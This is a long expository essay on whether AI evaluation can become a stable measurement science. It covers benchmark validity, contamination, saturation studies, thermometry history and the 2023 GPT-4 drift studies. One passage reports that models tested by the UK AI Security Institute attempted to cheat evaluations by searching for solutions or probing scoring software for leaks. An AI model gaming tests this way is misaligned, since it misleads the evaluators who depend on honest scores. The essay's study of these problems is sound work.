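# Can AI evaluation become a stable measurement science? The skeptical arguments and the replies

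## What a stable measurement science requires, and five arguments that AI cannot have one

AI evaluation means testing artificial intelligence systems to find out what they can do and how safely they do it. Most of the tests in dispute concern large language models, which are programs that learn from very large collections of text and then answer questions, write code or carry out tasks on a computer. Researchers usually compare AI systems with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule.

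Benchmarks have had a large influence on the field. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) recounts how a 1987 speech-recognition benchmark showed that the best AI of the day did no better than plain statistical methods, which helped to reduce interest and funding. The article also describes how ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, revived both in 2012. Outside research, developers now print scores in release announcements, and the scores also inform procurement guidelines and public policy, as Weidinger, Raji and colleagues point out in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025).

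All of these uses assume that a score means something, and many assume it will mean the same thing next year. Skeptics doubt the second assumption, and some doubt that any amount of work could make it true.

### How a model gets its score

MMLU, a benchmark from 2020, has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. To run it, a tester picks a model, usually one that a company hosts and makes available over the internet. The tester's software sends the model each question in a prompt, which contains instructions and perhaps a few worked examples. A scoring program checks the model's answers against the key, and the score is the share that are correct. In coding benchmarks, the scoring program runs the model's code to see whether it works.

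Other tests look less like an exam. The newsletter article *BYOB* describes one, Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for months of simulated time, ordering stock and setting prices, and is scored on its profit.

A model's score depends partly on the harness, the software around the model that sets its prompts, tools, memory, and limits on time or cost. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organization RAND, cites research showing that developers often report scores obtained with nonstandard prompts, and that outside testers often get substantially lower ones. Scores also vary from run to run because the same input can produce different outputs. Repeating the test helps, but it costs money. According to Weidinger and colleagues, running HELM, a Stanford suite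 of benchmarks, once on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models alone.

Suppose that a benchmark has 200 coding tasks. Model A solves 160 of them and model B solves 140, so they score 80% and 70%. The level is the score read as an amount, such as A's 80%. The order is the ranking that the scores imply, which here puts A above B. The tester repeats the test twice, and A solves 158 tasks and then 162, while B stays within about one task of 140. The test therefore has good reliability, which is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result.

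Now suppose that A's training data contained the answers to 60 of the tasks, a problem called contamination. A solved all 60, while B, which had seen none of the answers, solved 42. On the other 140 tasks, A solved 100 (71%) and B solved 98 (70%). Without the contaminated tasks, A's lead shrinks from 20 tasks to 2, which is no more than A's own variation between runs. A would still have scored about 80% on the original test every time, but the test lacked validity, the degree to which evidence supports the meaning that people give to a score. The tester wanted to measure coding ability (the construct, in psychological testing) but partly measured A's memory.

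Measuring the level of an ability also requires more than ranking models by it. *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement* (Tal, 2013) gives the example of mineral hardness. Geologists can rank minerals from softest to hardest, but they have no procedure for adding one mineral's hardness to another's, so sums and ratios of the numbers mean nothing. Even with temperature, 60 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 30, because the zero of the scale is arbitrary. A model that solves 80% of a coding benchmark has solved twice as many tasks as a model that solves 40%, but the benchmark on its own gives no reason to think it has twice the coding ability.

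### What a science would need

Weidinger and colleagues set out what AI evaluation would have to achieve to count as a science. It needs theories that yield testable hypotheses about what it studies. For example, a theory of coding ability might predict how fast a model's success falls as programs get longer. The field's instruments must give consistent results that generalize beyond the test conditions. Researchers must also refine the instruments over time and learn about their subject in the process. The paper contrasts this with the current habit of producing static benchmarks quickly and expecting each to become much less useful or obsolete within a few months.

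A measurement science that meets those criteria is stable if people can also compare its results across years. This requires results from different years to be on the same scale, or on scales with a known conversion. In a stable measurement science, then, people can repeat results, compare them across years and read them as amounts of a stated property.

Refinement and comparability can conflict. Weidinger and colleagues praise car-safety testing for broadening its idea of "crashworthiness", which in Europe came to include the safety of pedestrians and cyclists. That was probably an improvement, but ratings from before and after the change measure different properties. Timekeeping offers a better example. Tal notes that the designers of Coordinated Universal Time, the present atomic scale, took care to keep it compatible with the older astronomical scales while greatly reducing the uncertainty.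 So a field can improve its instruments and keep its results comparable, but someone has to link the old measurements to the new ones.

### The five arguments

1. Turnover. To repeat a measurement, a tester must be able to go back to the thing measured. Companies replace their models within months, alter hosted models without changing their names, and withdraw old ones. So outsiders cannot repeat many published results, and a comparison across years has no fixed object at either end.

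2. Optimization pressure. A score is evidence of a construct only while the two move together. Developers gain customers and investment from high scores, and they can raise a score by means that leave the construct where it was. So a benchmark loses its meaning as it becomes important, a pattern that social scientists know as Goodhart's law.

3. No population and no norms. A raw score is a bare count, and human tests give it meaning by comparing it with a norm, the distribution of scores in a reference population. AI models are a small and shifting collection of products, many of them descended from one another, and nobody can draw a representative sample of them. So a model's score has nothing to be high or low against.

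4. Open-ended tasks. A test can stand for a wider range of tasks only if that range has a boundary within which to sample. Developers design general-purpose models for uses that nobody has listed in advance. So a score on a finite test measures performance on that test and supports no claim about general ability.

5. Unlikeness to people. An exam tells an employer something about a person because people who pass it usually do so by means of knowledge and skills that they can use elsewhere. Models may reach the same answers by other means. So the evidence that makes a test valid for people does not carry over to models.

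Most of these arguments have been stated clearly in print. On turnover, *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026), a study of how language models change their tone in response to prompts, reports an obstacle to reproduction that the researchers could not control. They released their test items, prompts, scoring code and score tables, but the hosted models they had tested are "proprietary and mutable". On optimization, Lambert (2026) observes in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that the field has a much clearer method for raising scores than for creating meaningful benchmarks for the most advanced models.

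The classic source for the argument from open-ended tasks is Raji, Bender and colleagues' *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2022). The title comes from a Sesame Street book about a museum that supposedly holds everything in the world, but has a last door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. They argue that benchmarks of "general" ability are likewise presented as covering everything and cannot do so, because any benchmark is "inherently specific, finite and contextual". They object to calling benchmarks "general", but do not deny that they are useful.

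*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the argument from unlikeness. It argues that language models can perform impressively without mechanisms for causal modeling or for monitoring their own uncertainty, so evaluators who look only at outputs risk mistaking skill with language for knowledge. The argument about norms is harder to find in this form. Sarma and colleagues come close when they report that the human baselines that testers compare AI systems against often lack rigor and transparency.

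### From "has not" to "cannot"

The evidence for all five arguments concerns what has happened so far. Showing that AI evaluation can never become a stable measurement science requires a stronger premise, one that rules out every practice testers have adopted or might adopt.

| Argument | What the evidence supports | What "cannot" would require |
|---|---|---|
| Turnover | Companies change and withdraw models, and outsiders cannot retest them | No archive, version label or shared test could ever connect one generation of models to the next |
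| Optimization pressure | Well-known public tests lose their meaning, often within a few years | Developers can always raise the score on any test, including a secret or newly written one, without raising the construct |
| No population or norms | No agreed reference set of models exists | A score can get its meaning only from a reference population |
| Open-ended tasks | Existing benchmarks cover arbitrary slices of what models do | No bounded range of tasks is worth measuring, and no sample of tasks predicts performance outside it |
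| Unlikeness to people | Testers borrow human tests without showing that they work on models | No test could ever be validated on models in their own right |

Some entries in the right-hand column are more believable than others. The one about norms looks false as stated, because many measurements don't require a population. For example, a thermometer measures the temperature of a bath without any survey of other baths. The strong premise about optimization is also hard to accept in full. If a model keeps solving new coding tasks that its developer has never seen, it is hard to say what ability at that kind of task it lacks.

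Secrecy may not be enough, though, because the model itself can look for shortcuts. The newsletter essay *The Automated Understudy* quotes a July 2026 report in which the UK government's AI Security Institute said that every model it had tested for cheating had attempted it, for example by searching the internet for solutions or probing the evaluation software for leaks. Testers therefore have to protect the scoring as well as the questions, which makes the work harder and more expensive but not impossible.

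Several writers call the trouble structural. Sarma and colleagues write of "structural dynamics that will undermine any static evaluation", in a text that language models mostly drafted under the direction of human researchers. The three dynamics they name are saturation (when a benchmark no longer separates the best systems), contamination and optimization pressure. One of their examples is MMLU, on which GPT-3 scored about 43% when the benchmark appeared, against about 90% for human experts. By 2023 GPT-4 had reached 86.4%, and later models scored within a few points of each other in the high 80s.

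On the scale from "has not" to "cannot", they claim only that "static" tests cannot last. They propose an institution that evaluates continuously and refreshes its tests faster than developers can game them, with strict access controls on the questions and a portfolio of methods that wear out at different rates. They describe the field's validation problems as "not insurmountable".

Continuous evaluation would meet only part of the definition of stability, however. A stream of new tests can rank current models, but measuring progress over time takes further work. *BYOB* reports that models approached perfect scores on many tasks in a benchmark called BIG-Bench Hard, and that the best general-purpose model then scored 23.9% on its 2025 replacement, BIG-Bench Extra Hard. The score was lower because the new test is harder, and the two results are not on the same scale. Comparing them requires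 linking, which means placing two tests on one scale through shared questions or shared test-takers.

Pesce (2026) goes further than Sarma and colleagues in *Why Evals are Hard*, an essay that he had an AI system draft from his notes. He argues that better benchmarks will not close the gap and that the tools needed to sort models into regulatory classes "may not ever exist". First, as models become more general, testers end up trying to measure general intelligence, and psychologists have failed to agree on what that is in about 150 years of work on people. Second, classifying models by their benchmark scores gives developers another motive to optimize for the tests, and the scores come to reflect that effort more than capability. Third, as models take on tasks that last weeks or months, testing them takes as long and costs as much as employing them.

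None of these arguments shows that a stable measurement science of AI is impossible. The point about general intelligence is an inference from a long record of disagreement. It also applies only to someone who wants to measure general intelligence, and a regulator might need to know something much narrower, such as whether a model can break into a computer network. Regulation adds to the pressure to optimize, but that does not show that developers can raise the score on every test, including secret and new ones, without improving the property the test is meant to measure. Long tasks are expensive to run, which may stop people from measuring performance on them but does not make it impossible to measure. Pesce writes "may not", which is more cautious than his word "structural" suggests.

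*The Automated Understudy* raises a different difficulty. It criticizes the industry for treating each broken benchmark as a lapse in quality control, and asks what an unbroken one would measure. This is a fair question about the construct, and fixing faulty test items will not answer it. Similarly, the first recommendation in *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a paper on construct validity in language-model benchmarks, is to define the phenomenon. Specialists disagree about how bad the situation is. In *Benchmarking Culture*, the machine-learning researcher Ben Recht expects that people will judge generative AI by how they spend their money and that no leaderboard will help. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt told Quanta Magazine that benchmarks are broken but fixable.

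### Three replies

A defender of AI evaluation can answer each of the five arguments in one of three ways.

- The obstacle can be overcome. This reply denies the strong premise. If companies kept old models available to testers, for example, the turnover argument would lose much of its force. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) takes this line in its most ambitious form, with the hypothesis that AI systems have stable hidden attributes which the mathematics of measurement can recover from their behavior. It remains a hypothesis.
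- Other measurement fields share the obstacle. This reply accepts the premise and denies that the conclusion follows. If statisticians can follow the price of computers while the computers themselves keep changing, then change in the thing measured does not by itself rule out measurement. The reply works only where the likeness is close, and where the other field really did succeed.
- A weaker kind of measurement is enough. Here the defender gives up something, such as the level or the claim to general ability, and argues that what remains will do. A buyer choosing between two models may need only their order. A hospital may need only to know whether one system meets a requirement that it wrote down beforehand.

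The third reply contains the largest concession. A field that could produce only rankings, or only pass/fail verdicts, would be useful, but it would not be a stable measurement science in the full sense.

### How thermometers improved without a standard to check them against

Several of the five arguments reflect a more general worry. To find out whether a benchmark measures coding ability, a researcher seems to need an independent, trustworthy measure of coding ability, and if one existed, nobody would need the benchmark. Tal describes this circle as an old problem for all measurement, since researchers need a reliable instrument to test a theory of a quantity but need a theory of the quantity to test the instrument. The best-studied example is temperature, thanks to the philosopher and historian of science Hasok Chang.

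Early thermometry had no secure fixed point, and scientists had to learn how to produce one before they could rely on it. In 1776 the Royal Society in London appointed a committee because the best thermometers of the day gave boiling points for water that differed by several degrees Fahrenheit. Granados Mateo's *How scientists made temperature measurable* retells Chang's account of what the investigators found. They knew that the boiling point varied with air pressure, but it also seemed to depend on how the water boiled. The Genevan natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask to drive the dissolved air out of the water, which then reached 112.2°C at normal pressure before it boiled explosively. The eventual standard was the temperature of steam in a suitable vessel at a stated pressure.

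Fixed points did not settle how to measure the temperatures between them. Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004) compares thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and water, which agree at 0 and 100 degrees because their makers set them to. When the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one 26. To choose between them, a scientist would need to know which liquid expands evenly with temperature, and finding that out would require a thermometer he already trusted.

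The nineteenth-century French experimentalist Henri Victor Regnault got further by testing whether thermometers of one type agreed with each other when he varied details of their construction that should not matter. He did not try to prove that any thermometer was correct. According to Granados Mateo, mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass differed by more than 5°C at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within about 0.3°C of one another. This gave scientists a reason to prefer air thermometers without knowing the true temperature. In the terms of the coding example, Regnault tested reliability across changes of instrument and used the results to eliminate candidates that could not be valid.

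Later work built on such provisional choices. Claude Pouillet found that an air thermometer, alcohol thermometers and an electrical instrument all gave a freezing point for mercury near −40°C, and this agreement supported each of them. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed an absolute scale based on the theory of heat engines, revised it when the theory changed, and worked with James Joule to connect it to real gas thermometers. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration, in which scientists start with an inherited standard they know is imperfect and use it to get results that let them correct it. According to Tal, people first ranked things roughly from cold to hot, then used instruments to make the ranking more precise, and only later had scales on which the size of a difference was meaningful.

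This history shows that a field can begin to measure without a trusted standard or a finished theory, which refutes one version of the claim that AI evaluation cannot become a measurement science. AI researchers could apply Regnault's method directly by rewording prompts or substituting new questions of the same kind, then discarding the benchmarks whose scores change too much.

The comparison with thermometry is less helpful on the five arguments. Any laboratory can boil water again to repeat a measurement, but a company can withdraw a model and leave nothing to retest. AI companies also profit when their models score well, and thermometer makers have no similar interest in high readings.

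Epistemic iteration may also suit some kinds of property better than others. Tal doubts that it would work for questionnaires on well-being, partly because defining well-being involves ethical judgments. *Measure Development and the Hermeneutic Task*, a conference paper on Chang's method, similarly argues that people can standardize the meaning of "temperature" but not that of "quality of life". Some of the properties that AI testers care about are probably like temperature in this respect, and success at repairing a stated class of software faults is a fair candidate. "General intelligence" and "safety" look much more like quality of life.

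## What published reviews found wrong with AI benchmarks, and which faults can be repaired

*Measuring what Matters* gives the fullest account of how researchers build language-model benchmarks, reviewing 445 of them. The reviewers began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. They kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts contained "benchmark" and either "LLM" (large language model) or "language model". GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, then screened out papers that did not present a suitable test, leaving 522. Experts read those and kept 445.

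For each paper, one of 29 experts answered 21 questions about what the benchmark's makers wanted to measure, where they got the tasks, how they scored the answers and what they claimed about the results. Many of the experts' answers required judgment. The team answered the questions twice for 46 papers, and agreement between the two sets of answers averaged 0.52, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what random answers would produce. The percentages below are therefore approximate, even though they include decimals.

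Most papers (78.2%) defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 17.1% drew any of their tasks at random from a defined range, while 12.3% used only data that was easy to get and another 27.0% used some. Such data can mislead, as when questions come from a math exam that bans calculators. Their numbers are chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on them does not predict how it handles larger numbers. Just over half of the papers (53.4%) offered any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to measure.

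Only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. If two equally good models can each solve 80% of coding tasks of some kind, and each gets its own random set of 200, luck in the choice of tasks will often put their scores several points apart. A gap of up to about 8 points would be unremarkable. Giving both models the same tasks usually reduces the gap that luck can produce but does not eliminate it. A three-point lead reported without a test or an estimate of uncertainty may therefore be due only to luck.

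The review recommends that benchmark makers define the phenomenon they want to measure, avoid measuring anything else, build a representative set of tasks, state the limits of any data they reuse, prepare for contamination, compare models statistically, analyze the models' errors, and justify the benchmark's validity. All eight recommendations concern practice, and none implies that valid benchmarks are impossible. However, the review's sample leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, so its figures may not apply to some of the tests that developers advertise most.

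### Earlier reviews made similar complaints

Specialists already knew about these problems. *Measuring what Matters* credits a 2021 paper by Samuel Bowman and George Dahl, *What Will It Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, with stressing construct validity. The same year, Liao and colleagues surveyed criticism of benchmarks in fields from computer vision to recommender systems and found it "surprisingly consistent". The faults they listed included differences in how researchers implemented the same test, errors in the answer labels, leaks between training and test data, and comparisons with weak rivals. They also listed overfitting, which happens when researchers reuse one test set so often that their methods come to suit that set.

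That summary of Liao's survey comes from *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 critical publications from 2014 to 2024. The team, at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, started from well-cited critiques and followed their references and the later papers that cited them. They sorted the faults into nine groups, including weak construct validity, commercial pressure, and the habit of adopting a benchmark because others cite it. Because they looked for criticism, their collection shows what kinds of faults there are but not how common each one is.

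One of their examples shows how a high score can mislead even when nobody cheats. An image model achieved high accuracy at detecting collapsed lungs in X-rays by learning to spot chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat the condition. When researchers removed the images with drains, the model's performance fell by more than 20%.

Reviewers have made much the same complaints since 2021, so ignorance probably doesn't explain the faults. Eriksson and colleagues point to incentives, noting that high scores have commercial value and that machine-learning researchers give work on datasets less prestige than work on models. They also cite Reuel and colleagues' study of 24 leading language-model benchmarks, only four of which came with scripts for replicating the results. Developers could fix this by writing the scripts, which takes some effort but no new research.

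### How many benchmarks have worn out

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation in 60 text benchmarks. For each one, they divided the gap between the scores of the best and fifth-best models by the uncertainty they would expect from a test of that size. Their saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is that ratio. The index is 1 when the top five models are tied and falls toward 0 as the gap grows relative to the uncertainty. They found that 29 benchmarks had an index of at least 0.7, which they call high saturation.

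The figure of 29 depends heavily on how the researchers counted each test's questions. To stop very large tests from dominating the results, they used the square root of the number of questions, so a test with 10,000 questions counts as if it had 100. If the best model scores 90% on such a test and the fifth-best scores 88%, the gap is about 4.5 times the uncertainty when all 10,000 questions are counted. The index is then practically zero, and the benchmark looks healthy. When the test counts as 100 questions, the gap is less than half the uncertainty, the index is 0.82, and the benchmark looks worn out.

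As a check, Akhtar and colleagues repeated the analysis counting every question. The benchmarks' order from least to most saturated stayed much the same (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same category out of five. The study is therefore better evidence of how benchmarks rank by saturation than of how many are saturated.

The researchers also looked for causes of saturation. The share of saturated benchmarks rose from 42.9% among those less than two years old to 54.5% among those more than five years old, but the trend was not statistically significant. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the saturation formula depends on uncertainty, which falls as the number of questions rises. Tests written by experts seemed to hold up better than others of similar age. BIG-Bench Hard is given as an example, although *BYOB* reports near-perfect scores on it. The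 researchers took their scores from public leaderboards, which often omit new models.

The finding most relevant to the argument from optimization pressure is that benchmarks with private questions were about as saturated as public ones. Akhtar and colleagues conclude that privacy alone does not protect a test, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, far too few to settle the matter. Saturation is also a poor measure of the damage that optimization does. If every leading model passes a valid test, the models may have mastered the task, and the test can still measure weaker ones.

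### Whether tests of the same property agree

A benchmark that is not saturated may still measure the wrong thing. Sang Truong and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford University contributed to two studies of what benchmarks measure. The Italian technology site TecnoAndroid reported that both studies were due to be presented at the Conference on Language Modeling in San Francisco in October 2026.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) applied two checks from psychology. Tests of the same property should rank models similarly (convergent validity), and their rankings should agree less with those from tests of different properties (discriminant validity). The researchers ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of capabilities such as reasoning and 39 of safety properties such as bias. They set aside eight benchmarks that were saturated or too sensitive to answer format,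 then compared the rankings on the other 48.

The capability tests passed the first check, since tests of the same ability ranked models similarly, but mostly failed the second, since tests of different abilities did too. Reasoning tests, for example, agreed with knowledge tests about as closely as they agreed with each other. A buyer could trust such a ranking to identify the stronger models, but couldn't tell whether they were stronger at reasoning or at something more general. Desai and colleagues did not control for general ability, which may drive scores on all of these tests.

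Many of the safety tests failed the first check. Rankings on different tests of bias, or of refusing harmful requests, were often almost unrelated, and some ran in opposite directions. A shared scoring format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. The tests may disagree because they are poor, but two good tests could also disagree if "bias" covers several distinct properties.

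BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, may measure reasoning ability as well as bias. One question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct response is that the question can't be answered. A model that picks John may be relying on a stereotype or just reasoning badly. Koyejo also objects, TecnoAndroid reports, that a biased model will pass if it is clever enough to spot the trick. In the study, accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with results on reasoning tests than with results on other bias tests, by an average of 0.15. Yet BBQ is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model.

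Desai and colleagues also repeated their analysis separately on 27 models released before October 2024 and 26 released later, and the main findings held in both groups. This is modest evidence against the strongest form of the turnover argument, because what the researchers learned about the tests still held after the models changed.

### Repairing definitions, claims and data

The first repair is to define what a benchmark should measure before writing its questions. In 2025, Hanna Wallach, one of Desai's co-authors, and other colleagues proposed that AI evaluators adopt a four-level scheme from social science. The first level is the background concept, which covers everything people mean by a word such as "bias". The second is the systematized concept, an explicit definition the evaluator chooses from those meanings. The third is the instrument, such as a set of questions with a scoring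 rule, and the fourth is the individual measurements it produces.

The scheme helps a critic find where a test fails. Suppose BBQ's makers had defined bias as a tendency to fall back on stereotypes when a text gives no evidence. Someone who thinks bias means unequal treatment in hiring would object at the second level, to the definition. Koyejo's objection applies at the third level, because careful reading also improves scores on the questions, even if we accept the makers' definition. Better questions could answer Koyejo's objection, but not the objection to the definition.

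A second repair is to match the claim to the evidence, the subject of a 2025 framework by Olawale Salaudeen and colleagues. *Measuring what Matters* judges GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, a generally valid measure of performance on such problems, though contamination has probably raised scores over time. A claim that a model is good at logical reasoning in general needs more evidence, such as results on reasoning problems without arithmetic. Someone who lacks that evidence can collect it or make the narrower claim.

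The third repair is to publish more detailed results. Every benchmark run produces a record of each question, answer and mark, but researchers often release only the total. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) proposes releasing the whole record, along with the test conditions, wherever law and ethics allow. To show that this is feasible, the paper presents OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 questions.

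With such records, an analyst can check whether stronger models do better on each question. If weaker models get a question right more often, its answer key may be wrong. The records can also expose leaks. In the earlier coding example, model A had trained on some of the answers, but this could not be seen from the totals. The full record would show that A solved all of those tasks but far fewer of the rest. If those tasks had been online before A's training and the others had not, an analyst would have good reason to suspect contamination.

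There is little evidence so far that any of these repairs produces a better benchmark. *Measuring what Matters* offers a checklist but does not test benchmarks that follow it, and Akhtar and colleagues' findings about test size and expert authorship are only correlations. The most encouraging result comes from the second Stanford study, *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026). It argues that a single failure rate on a multilingual safety test combines the model's own safety, the difficulty of the prompt, the effect of the language and faults in translation.

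They separated these factors with a statistical model fitted to 1.9 million responses. It predicted results even in a language they had left out, scoring 0.875 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while simple failure rates predicted them poorly. The method also found severe mistranslations, which native speakers confirmed. The psychologists' tools therefore helped researchers interpret one benchmark better and gave them a list of questions to fix. These results don't show whether the corrected benchmark would predict a model's behavior in actual use.

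### Faults that better practice would not remove

Most of the faults reported in these reviews come from carelessness, cost or incentives. Some of these causes overlap, since a rushed researcher may also be saving money, but the main cause of a fault affects what kind of repair could work.

| Main cause | Typical faults | What a repair needs |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Vague definitions, wrong answer keys, claims wider than the tasks | Better habits and stricter peer review |
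| Cost | Too few questions, convenient data, too few repeated runs | Money and shared data |
| Incentives | Selective reporting, training on the test, secrecy about test conditions | Outside testers and rules that developers cannot waive |
| Limits of principle | Disputed concepts; the conflict between fresh questions and fixed ones | A choice about what to give up, or a way to link different tests |

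Only the fault in the last row could support a claim that stable measurement is impossible. Eriksson and colleagues come closest to making that claim. Drawing on earlier critics, they write that concepts such as bias and fairness are "inherently contested, messy, and shifting", so benchmarks meant to measure them will inevitably give a false sense of certainty. This is a strong argument against a test meant to measure fairness as such. But a tester can still measure something narrower in the same way every year, such as the difference between a model's error rates on questions about men and about women. People could accept those figures and still disagree about whether the difference is unfair.

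The conflict between fresh and fixed questions is more troublesome because it affects even tests of well-defined skills. Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025) encounter it in *Benchmarking is Broken*, where they try to solve the problem of contamination by making AI testing more like a supervised exam. In their prototype, PeerBench, a contributor writes a private test and a scoring program, then files a digital fingerprint of both so that any later change can be detected. The contributor runs the test on every registered model. At least three reviewers rate the test, and their ratings and the contributor's reputation determine its weight. The platform eventually retires the test and publishes it for anyone to audit, and the test never counts toward the scores of models that arrive later.

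The proposal addresses incentives as well as leaks, since contributors and reviewers would put down deposits and lose them for misconduct. But it would be expensive, because somebody has to keep writing good questions. The paper reports no trial showing that PeerBench's scores are more valid than those of ordinary benchmarks. Questions could still leak, because they pass through a company's systems when its model is tested and could end up in the training data for its next model.

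Wohnig and colleagues acknowledge that the fairest comparison would give every model the same secret questions at the same time and then discard them. But next year's models would then face different questions, and nobody could compare their scores directly with this year's. Testing each model as soon as it arrives has the same problem, because models that arrive at different times face different questions. They call for adjusting scores so that they remain comparable. Yet PeerBench scores each model with a weighted average of its results, and the weights reflect the quality of the tests but not their difficulty.

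Testers could link one year's test to the next by giving old models the new questions. Suppose that last year's best model scored 80% on last year's test and scores 60% on this year's. A new model that scores 75% this year looks worse than the old one did, but it is 15 points ahead on the same questions. The old model cannot have trained on questions written after its release, so contamination is less of a worry for it. The comparison works only if the old model is still available and unchanged.

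## GPT-4 in 2023: models that change or disappear while they are being measured

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) reported that GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, had changed a great deal in three months. The paper compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and of its weaker predecessor, GPT-3.5. OpenAI offered all four through its API, which lets outside software send requests to a hosted model.

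The first version of the paper covered four tasks, but most of the attention went to one, which asked GPT-4 whether numbers such as 17,077 were prime. GPT-4 was right about 98% of the time in March and about 2% in June. Confino (2023), in *Over just a few months, ChatGPT went from correctly answering a simple math problem...*, reported the fall in Fortune, and many readers concluded that OpenAI had made its model worse.

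A later version of the paper covered eight tasks and used a different set of numbers for the prime test. It gives these results for GPT-4:

| Task | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Telling prime from composite numbers: correct answers | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Counting "happy numbers": correct answers | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Easy coding problems: code that runs and passes as submitted | 52% | 10% |
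| The same code after removing stray formatting | 52% | 70% |
| Sensitive questions: direct answers | 21% | 5% |
| Opinion-survey questions: direct answers | 97.6% | 22.1% |

GPT-3.5 often changed in the opposite direction, rising from 49.6% to 76.2% on the prime test. Random variation between runs doesn't explain such differences. On the opinion survey, GPT-3.5 changed about 27% of its answers between March and June, while two runs of the March version disagreed on only 2.8% of the questions and two runs of the June version on only 7.0%.

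### What the prime-number test measured

In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) replied to the first version of the paper by distinguishing a model's capability (what it can do) from its behavior (what it does in response to a particular prompt). They say a model gets its capabilities from a long and expensive first stage of training, which the company never repeats. Its behavior depends heavily on fine-tuning, a cheaper stage that companies redo regularly. We should therefore expect a model's behavior to change much more than its capabilities.

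Narayanan and Kapoor also noticed that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. A model that always answers "prime" without doing any arithmetic scores 100% on such a test, and one that always answers "composite" scores 0%. A fall from 98% to 2% may therefore mean only that the model's default answer changed. With 500 composite numbers added, both models would score 50%. When Narayanan and Kapoor tested the models on 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite", while GPT-3.5 had switched in the opposite direction. They judged all four models "equally awful".

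Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers of their own, which is why the later figures are 84.0% and 51.1%. The June score supports the reply, because that version labeled nearly 99% of the numbers composite and scored barely higher than it would have by labeling every number composite. The March score seems to contradict the reply, since a model that always gives the same answer can't score 84%.

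The choice of composite numbers probably explains the disagreement. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, where about two thirds of composites are even or end in 5. A model that labeled those composite and everything else prime would get every prime right and about 67% of the composites, or about 84% overall. Narayanan and Kapoor used only products of two primes and left out any with a factor below 30, so that looking at the last digit would not help. The match doesn't prove that GPT-4 worked this way, but a model could score 84% without being able to test for primes. The paper's examples fit this reading. In March GPT-4 correctly identified 9,175 as divisible by 5 but wrongly labeled 4,323 as not divisible by 3.

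Scores on the happy-number task, which Chen and colleagues added later, are harder to explain by guessing. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 is happy because 1 + 9 = 10 and 1 + 0 = 1. The models had to count the happy numbers in a short interval. No single answer was right for more than about a third of the questions, so the March version could not have scored 83.6% by repeating one answer.

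When prompted to think step by step, the March version wrote more than 2,000 characters per answer, while the June version usually gave only a number, most often 1. Without that instruction, the March version scored 27.0% and the June version 32.0%. So the June version was no worse at answering directly, but it had stopped writing out its working when asked. In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) said that slightly different prompts were needed to bring out the capability.

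Their distinction between capability and behavior makes measurement harder. If capability means what a model could do with the best possible prompt, a test with one prompt shows only the least the model can do, and no number of failures proves that a capability is gone. Behavior under a stated prompt is much easier to measure, but people usually want to know something broader. Behavior matters too, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a change in it may hurt a company whose software depends on a certain prompt as much as lost capability would.

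The coding results depended heavily on the scoring program. The June version put formatting marks around its code, so the code failed when the researchers submitted it unchanged. After they removed the marks, the June version scored 70%, up from 52% for the earlier version. Whether this counts as progress depends on whether someone wants working programs or a model that follows instructions to output only code.

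### Changes by the company, the host and the tester

A score may fail to repeat because the company changed the model without renaming it (a silent update) or withdrew it (deprecation), because another company hosts the model differently, or because the tester used a different harness. These causes need different remedies, though people often describe all of them as "the model changed".

Chen and colleagues could compare the two versions only because OpenAI had dated them. Users without a dated version had much less evidence of whether the model had changed. The software developer Simon Willison doubted that GPT-4 had become weaker, but in a post that July he complained that OpenAI changed its platform in "completely undocumented and mysterious ways every few months" (Willison, 2023).

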